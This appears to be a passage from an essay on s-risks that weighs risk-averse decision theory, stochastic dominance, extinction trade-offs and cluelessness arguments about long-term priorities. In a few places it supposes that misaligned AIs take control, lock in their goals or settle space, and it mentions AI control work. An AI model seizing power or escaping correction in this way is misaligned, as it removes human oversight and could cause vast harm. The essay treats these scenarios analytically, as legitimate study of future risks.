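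The probability of the miserable future matters much more. If we keep Pettigrew's other numbers, the ranking flips back once that probability falls below about 4 in 100 million for k = 1.5, or about 1 in 100 million for k = 2. Raising k above 2 barely lowers this limit, because the miserable future is then weighed mainly against the middling one, which is almost certain and so keeps nearly all its weight. If the miserable future had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the donor would need a k of about 460 to prefer extinction. With a k that high, Sheila would rather see one new species for certain than have a 99% chance of seeing 100.

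Even without risk aversion, the Quiet End Foundation has the higher expected value once the probability of the miserable future exceeds about 1 in 100,000, because that future is then at least as likely as the happy one. So in this model, moderate risk aversion changes which option is better only if the miserable future has a probability between roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Estimates of s-risk well above and well below that range are hard to rule out.

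The value of the middling future is just as important, and Pettigrew's figure of 10¹¹ units is very low. If that future lasted a billion years with 10 billion people, this would amount to about a third of a second of extraordinary happiness per person per year. If it were six seconds instead, donors with k = 1.5 and k = 2 would both choose the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew allows that the middling future may contain many miserable lives as well as happy ones, which could explain the low net value, but such a future might include an s-risk that can't be seen from the total.

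If the tails are heavy enough, risk aversion can give the future as a whole a risk-weighted value of minus infinity. In Wilkinson's model of life spreading through space, the good and bad tails both have an index of one half, so the expected value is undefined. If k is above 2, the good tail adds only a finite amount to the risk-weighted value, but the bad tail's contribution is still infinite.

### Being cautious on other people's behalf

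So far, the conclusion applies only to donors who are themselves risk-averse. Pettigrew uses an example about eight roped climbers to extend it to everyone. Their leader must decide whether to go on, and a fall would badly injure the whole group. All eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each result would be, but five would take the risk and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a decision could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

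Buchak's own, stricter principle is that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew rejects this because it would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious determine the choice. But he thinks most people are fairly risk-averse and that future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

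Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead explain the climbing case by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious that patient is in general.

The idea becomes harder to apply when our choices determine who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's settled thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child is born, the parent's choice is wrong by that child's standards, because the cautious child's standards favor waiting and the risk-loving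 child's favor not waiting.

We could judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people it would create, but then we might have to choose a slightly worse life for a child simply because that child would mind risk less. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues more generally that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies.

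These objections don't affect donors who are cautious on their own account. For them, Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that over many choices, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximizing expected value. For example, with r(p) = p², Sheila turns down the gamble on a single trip, but if she were planning more than about 800 independent trips, she would prefer to gamble on every one. Good and bad luck cancel out more as the number of trips grows. She has about a 71% chance of seeing more species by gambling over 800 trips, and about a 98% chance over 10,000. This averaging doesn't happen if all the choices affect the same s-risk.

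### Does caution favour extinction?

Even a very cautious donor has a better option than the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the donor could work directly on the dangers that would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism.

In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. It lowers the probability of the happy future by a hundred times that amount, and the probability of the middling future by about ten million times that amount. A charity that moved a one-in-a-trillion probability from the miserable future to the middling one would do more good by the cautious donor's own standards, without making extinction more likely.

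Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully. Realistic attempts would involve war, engineered diseases or reckless AI development, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world. So one can accept risk-weighting and Pettigrew's values and still reject the practical conclusion.

Another of their examples separates aversion to risk from concern about suffering. Two inhabited planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, and otherwise both will become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², each planet's future is worth less than an empty planet, so humanity will end life on its own planet sooner or later. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing the means to prevent civilization on the other planet too.

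| | Dystopia on the other planet | No civilization there | Utopia there | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 30% | 0% | 70% | −2 |
| Extinction later | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia, so anyone minimizing expected suffering would wait. But the risk-averse person would prefer extinction now, because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, and the formula gives that loss heavy weight.

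### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Risk-averse people may also have less freedom to depart from expected value than these examples suggest. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) starts from stochastic dominance, which Buchak's theory respects. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

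Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, which rules out causing a death. But the total value of the world also depends on many things the choice doesn't affect, and we are very uncertain about their value. For any total x, the gamble raises the world's value to at least x if it succeeds and the value of everything else is below x by up to two lives. It lowers the world's value below x if it fails and the value of everything else exceeds x by less than one life. The range in which success helps is twice as wide as the range in which failure hurts. If our uncertainty is spread out smoothly enough, the gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching every total, and even a very cautious person should take it.

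Tarsney works out how closely stochastic dominance matches expected value when we are 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of some central figure. A chance of saving two lives, set against a 50% chance of causing one death, has to exceed 25% to be better in expectation and about 25.2% to be dominant. A chance of saving 2,000 lives has to exceed only 0.025% to be better in expectation, but about 0.3%, twelve times as much, to be dominant. Even an infinite gain would need a chance of about 0.3% to be dominant.

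Greater background uncertainty lowers this limit. When the alternative is to save one life for certain, stochastic dominance requires the long shot only if its probability is above very roughly 1 divided by the width of the range that contains half of the background probability. Tarsney thinks this range is at least a billion lives wide, so the limit is probably no higher than about 10⁻⁹. Below the limit, stochastic dominance permits either choice, so we may decline a 10⁻³⁰ chance of enabling 10⁵² lives even though it is worth 10²² lives in expectation.

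The relevant probability is how much an action changes the chance of the s-risk, not the chance itself. If the alternative is certain to save a thousand lives instead of one, the limit is about a thousand times higher.

Tarsney uses a story to explain how distant galaxies could affect what we ought to do here, odd as that may seem. Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, often in the thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him anything, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. A utilitarian who is uncertain how much welfare the universe contains is in the same position.

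The result requires background uncertainty with tails at least as heavy as an exponential curve's. Tarsney thinks this is easy to justify, because nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, and giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution heavy-tailed. Tarsney says little about the harder problem of an infinite universe.

The same reasoning applies to Pettigrew's donor. If the background uncertainty has exponential tails and half of its probability is spread over a range of 10¹⁹ units, about the value of one long happy future, one of Tarsney's theorems implies that the Happy Future Fund dominates doing nothing. A donor with any of the risk functions above would then have to prefer the fund, however cautious they were. If the range is only a billion units, the theorem does not guarantee this. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends partly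 on leaving the rest of the universe out of the calculation.

Someone who counts only suffering can't use Tarsney's result in this form, because it requires totals with no upper or lower limit, and suffering can't fall below zero. A harm that is sure to happen rules out the lowest totals of suffering, while a small chance of an astronomical harm leaves them possible. So the small chance is never worse than the sure harm by stochastic dominance, however large the astronomical harm would be.

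## Is the expected suffering large enough to change what people should do?

The expected suffering from s-risks should change what people do only if reducing it does more good than the other things they could do with the same effort. We can compare it with the suffering that exists today, the suffering in ordinary futures, and the value humanity would lose by going extinct.

### Present suffering and ordinary futures

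The comparison with present suffering is the simplest, because it doesn't require weighing suffering against anything else. Imagine a charity that can spare 10,000 hens a year in a battery cage. An s-risk in which 10¹⁴ beings live as badly as those hens for a thousand years would contain 10¹⁷ years of similar suffering. To do as much good as the charity, a project with the same budget would have to lower the probability of this s-risk by

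10⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁻¹³.

If the s-risk has a 0.1% chance of happening, the project has to remove one ten-billionth of the risk. If the chance is one in a billion, it has to remove one ten-thousandth, which is a lot for a small budget. In both cases, the project has to lower the probability of a distant catastrophe by 10⁻¹³. Nobody can measure a change that small, whereas the charity can count the hens it helps.

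To compare s-risks with ordinary futures, DiGiovanni relies on two claims. The first is that a fairly small set of factors accounts for much of expected suffering, and that people today can influence some of them. Otherwise, reducing suffering would be like trying to improve mental health when most mental illnesses have no common cause and each must be treated separately. The second claim is that turning a worst-case future into a median one prevents many times more suffering than turning a median future into one with none.

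The second claim leaves out probability. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a median future with 100 units of suffering and a 1% chance of a worst future with 10,000. Turning the worst future into a median one prevents 1% × 9,900 = 99 units in expectation. Abolishing suffering in the median future also prevents 99% × 100 = 99 units. The worst case therefore deserves priority only if it is even more extreme than this, or if people can do more about it. In one of the lognormal examples, the worst 1% of futures hold 37% of expected suffering. Removing a given fraction of that suffering is then worth about 0.6 times as much as removing the same fraction from all other futures.

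Another reason to start with the worst cases is that future people may not be able to fix them, for example if a dictatorship becomes permanent or nobody can correct an AI's goals. DiGiovanni expects that future people may be willing and able to end familiar kinds of suffering, such as those due to poverty and congenital disease, without our help.

### Extinction as the alternative

Much of the work on the long-term future aims to prevent extinction. Let V be the value of the future that extinction would destroy, and B how bad the s-risk would be. If the same effort removes the same fraction of either risk, work on the s-risk does more good when

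P(s-risk) × B > P(extinction) × V, or B/V > P(extinction)/P(s-risk).

If extinction has a 10% chance and the s-risk has a 0.1% chance, the s-risk's expected harm is larger only if the s-risk is more than 100 times as bad as the lost future is good. If the s-risk has a one-in-a-million chance, which the published estimates can't rule out, it has to be more than 100,000 times as bad.

This formula leaves out two things. A humanity that avoids extinction still faces the s-risk, and preventing the s-risk makes room for a better future. Suppose every future without either catastrophe is worth V. With the original probabilities, the two kinds of work are then equally good when

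0.1 × (0.899V − 0.001B)/0.9 = 0.001 × (B + V),

which gives B = 89V. The simple formula's answer of 100 is close enough, given how uncertain the probabilities are.

### How much does suffering count?

For a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, few s-risks are 100 times as bad as the lost future is good. In Althaus and Gloor's example, the 10²⁵ unhappy lives are only a ten-billionth as bad as the 10³⁵ happy ones are good. To be 100 times as bad, an s-risk would need about as many victims as the best future has happy people, and their suffering would have to be 100 times as intense as that happiness. This may be possible, but only for the most extreme s-risks, which are also the least likely.

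The answer changes quickly for someone who gives suffering more weight. Suppose the future that extinction would prevent contains 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and the probabilities are again 10% and 0.1%.

| Weight of one unit of suffering | Net value of the lost future | Suffering an s-risk must exceed to take priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,900 units |
| 10 | 90 | 900 units |
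| 50 | 50 | 100 units |
| 100 | 0 | 0 units |

Giving suffering more weight makes the s-risk worse. It also makes the lost future less valuable, because even a good future contains some suffering. In this example, the future contains a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, so with a weight of 100, preventing extinction is worth nothing. With a higher weight, extinction would count as the better outcome, but someone with this view, like Pettigrew's cautious donor, could work directly on preventing the suffering.

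On some views, happy lives can't make up for miserable ones. Negative utilitarians give at least some kinds of suffering absolute priority, so they would reject any increase in those kinds, whatever the benefits. The Asymmetry is the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. DiGiovanni points out that someone who accepts the Asymmetry can still care as much about existing people's happiness as about their suffering.

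On the Asymmetry, extinction is still bad for the people it kills, but not because it prevents happy lives. A 10% chance that 8 billion people die early amounts to 800 million expected early deaths. If a miserable life is as bad as an early death, a 0.1% chance of an s-risk that creates 800 billion miserable lives is equally important. If the s-risk created 10¹⁴ miserable lives instead, it would be 125 times as important.

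DiGiovanni also describes a common view that each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the first. If the total value of happy lives could never exceed that of 10²⁰ happy lives counted in full, the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example would outweigh the 10³⁵ happy ones by at least 100,000 to 1.

Someone unsure which of these views is right might look for work that is good under most of them. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing severe suffering meets this standard, because people agree more about what is terrible than about what makes life good. But people can agree that suffering is bad and still disagree about priorities. MacAskill argues that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, since humanity would then have time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that survival doesn't guarantee humanity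 that chance. AIs might take control, or settlers might spread so far through space that they can no longer coordinate.

### Can anyone prevent the worst cases?

So far, we have assumed that the same effort removes the same fraction of either risk. If the effort removes ten times as large a fraction of the s-risk as of the other risk, the required factor falls from 100 to 10. If it removes a hundredth as large a fraction, the factor rises to 10,000.

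DiGiovanni gives some reasons why s-risks might be easier to reduce. Preventing extinction by AI may require making AIs' goals match human intentions almost perfectly, while preventing s-risks might only require steering AIs away from spite and from bargaining habits that lead to destructive conflict. It may also be easier to keep cruel people from gaining power than to predict how an unfamiliar kind of AI will behave. However, extra effort helps only if these problems are hard enough that AI developers won't solve them anyway.

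Neglect could make a larger difference. If each doubling of the number of people working on a risk removes the same fraction of it, the fraction one more person removes is inversely proportional to the number already working on it. If 50 people work on s-risks, the upper end of the estimate by 80,000 Hours, and a hypothetical 5,000 work on extinction risks, one more person would remove 100 times as large a fraction of s-risk as of extinction risk. The required factor would then fall from 100 to 1.

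But people can reduce s-risks without meaning to. Many people try to reduce political polarization to improve government, which might also make s-risks less likely. If 450 people were doing equally useful work for other reasons, the advantage from neglect would fall from 100 to 10. A field can also be small because nobody has found much that works. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top priorities, and advises people to understand the area well before pursuing substantive goals.

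Some efforts also cancel each other out. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent suffering while another lobbies for it to build a great civilization. If they are equally effective, both waste their money, and they would do better to agree on how to explore space with less risk of suffering.

### When helping and harming are about equally likely

An attempt to prevent an s-risk could also cause one. If a is the probability that a project prevents an s-risk, b the probability that it causes one, and both s-risks would be equally large, the expected suffering it prevents is

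(a − b) × suffering in the s-risk.

Suppose a project lowers the probability of an s-risk by a in some ways and raises it by b in others. The s-risk would contain 10¹⁸ units of suffering, and a is three in a billion. If b is zero, the project prevents 3 × 10⁹ units in expectation. If b is also three in a billion, it prevents none, and if b is four in a billion, it adds 10⁹ units. If the s-risk were a thousand times larger, each result would be a thousand times larger too, but a harmful project would still be harmful.

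DiGiovanni describes several ways well-meant work might backfire. Campaigning for moral concern for digital minds might lead a future civilization to value their lives and so create more of them, and some of those lives could be miserable. Better AI alignment could let a malevolent person control a powerful AI. Promoting the view that preventing suffering matters most might lead some followers to take drastic steps based on a poor understanding of the consequences.

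Narrowly targeted projects affect fewer things, so they have fewer ways to go wrong. But they often depend on one detailed account of how an s-risk would happen, and they may achieve nothing if that account is wrong. Broader efforts, such as strengthening democratic institutions, could help in many possible futures but have more side effects. DiGiovanni thinks research on cooperation between AIs is arguably safer than general work on alignment.

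### The cluelessness objection

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cases of not knowing an action's consequences. The choice between cake and ice cream is a simple case, because we have no reason to think one is more likely than the other to lead to a catastrophe. Greaves thinks we can ignore the possibility of catastrophe in such cases. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

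In a complex case, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but don't know how to weigh them. For example, AI alignment might prevent an s-risk, or it might give a sadist control of an obedient AI, and we have no obvious reason to treat the two chances as equal.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the most pessimistic reasonable estimate is that a project raises the probability of an s-risk by 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the most optimistic is that it lowers it by 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the s-risk contains 10¹⁸ units of suffering, the project's expected effect ranges from adding 2 billion units to preventing 5 billion. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable estimate, so the project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen argues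 that many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, conflict with plausible assumptions of this kind.

It would not help if the project were also certain to prevent a million units of ordinary suffering, because the range would still extend from almost −2 billion to just over +5 billion. A larger s-risk would widen the range in both directions. So under this rule, the argument that even a small chance of preventing an s-risk is worth taking fails unless people can also show that the chance of causing one is smaller.

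DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we know even less than this. Many possible futures haven't occurred to anyone, and we can describe the others only in vague terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over". The possibilities we have thought of may also be a biased sample. People who like to take action may think of more reasons a project would help, while people who fear making things worse may think of more ways it could go wrong.

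DiGiovanni gives the example of work on AI control, which aims to keep an AI from doing harm even if it has bad goals. Such work might prevent a disaster, but it might also make AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni supposes that it could change the probability of AIs taking power from humans and then settling space by −2 to +1 percentage points. For a future in which benevolent humans settle space, the range is −0.5 to +1. DiGiovanni says these numbers come "out of thin air", but sees no good reason to replace the ranges with more precise numbers.

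According to DiGiovanni, a project is robust only if the outcome it aims for is better than the alternatives and the project makes that outcome more likely without side effects that outweigh the benefit. DiGiovanni thinks we can't show either, and concludes that a purely impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to prefer one strategy to another. Ordinary moral reasons, such as honesty and care for people we love, would still apply.

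### Three replies

One reply, which DiGiovanni proposed in the guide to s-risks two years earlier, is to focus on lasting states that the world could enter soon. If an AI could permanently lock in its goals within a few decades, people need to know which lasting states are more likely to lead to s-risks and how to make those states less likely now, but they don't need to predict the next million years in detail.

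DiGiovanni has since come to think that this reply fails. Suppose a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future under misaligned AIs to one under benevolent humans, but also moves 1 percentage point from the AI future to one under malevolent humans. Suppose also that the benevolent future is between 1 and 100 units better than the AI future, and the malevolent future is between 1 and 1,000 units worse than it. The project's expected value then ranges from 0.1 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.9 units to 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.99 units, so it could be good or bad overall. For s-risks, the range of possible harm in the malevolent future could easily be much wider.

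A second reply is that we can help future people, who will know more than we do about the dangers they face. We could leave them money, research and institutions, and encourage norms against risking immense suffering. But we would still have to predict whether they will use these resources well. DiGiovanni also points out that money saved for later can't pay for something that is only possible now, and that research can lead researchers to choose a worse project.

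A third reply is to reduce risk factors for s-risks, which Baumann compares with risk factors for disease. High blood pressure makes several diseases more likely, so it makes sense to lower it without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Sadism among powerful people, political polarization and a willingness to cause suffering might similarly contribute to many different s-risks. Vinding uses such factors as proxies for future suffering because people can observe and influence them. Several factors together may be especially dangerous. If three factors each triple the risk and their effects multiply, together they make it 27 times as high. It may therefore be better to keep every factor within safe limits than to eliminate one of them.

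Proxies help more with one of DiGiovanni's two requirements than with the other. Surveys can measure whether a programme reduced polarization, but not whether less polarization makes s-risks less likely. People may also focus so much on improving a proxy that they neglect the suffering it stands for.

### Does every estimate have to agree?

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) rejects the maximality rule, which says that one option is better than another only if every reasonable estimate favours it. Suppose a group of beings faces lifelong torture, and you could take an action that might prevent all of it but might, on the most pessimistic estimate, add a nanosecond. The rule doesn't favour this action over doing nothing. Vinding finds this implausible and suggests that one option can be better than another to some degree.

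Vinding divides the midpoint of an action's range by half the range's width as a simple measure of how much better the action is than doing nothing. The project that prevents between −2 billion and +5 billion units scores 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. If the whole range lies above zero, the score is set at 1. The action in the torture case scores almost 1.

If the s-risk were a thousand times larger, the project's score against doing nothing would still be 0.43. But larger stakes can make the project preferable to a sure benefit, because they raise the midpoint of the project's range without changing the sure benefit. Vinding recommends putting more resources into options with higher scores, and thinks the most promising options are research that improves our estimates and flexible resources that people can use later.

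The score depends heavily on the most extreme estimates. If the pessimistic estimate were −6 billion instead of −2 billion, the project's score would fall from 0.43 to −0.09, and nobody knows exactly which estimates are too extreme to be reasonable. Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument, but one judge thought this vagueness could prevent the method from giving any clear advice. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, the competition received 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, decided that none deserved the additional prize of up to $50,000.

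In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley shows that we can rule out some options even if we accept the maximality rule. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates. One project gains 10 units on the first and loses 8 on the second, and another does the reverse. Each project is worse than doing nothing on one of the estimates. But tossing a coin to choose between them gains 1 unit in expectation on both, so we can rule out doing nothing. Aldred and Tremlett include a judge's reply that being best on one estimate is only weak support for an option, because the option may still be terrible on another.

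In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues propose setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. If we know that a charity will spare 10,000 hens from spending a year in a cage, but can't tell whether its long-term effects are good or bad, we still have a reason to support it. We would have no such reason to support an s-risk project if we were clueless about all of its effects. They conclude that their approach favours helping beings in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. They acknowledge that it can rank options in a circle, which violates transitivity, but they describe a way to apply it over time that keeps those who follow it from being exploited.
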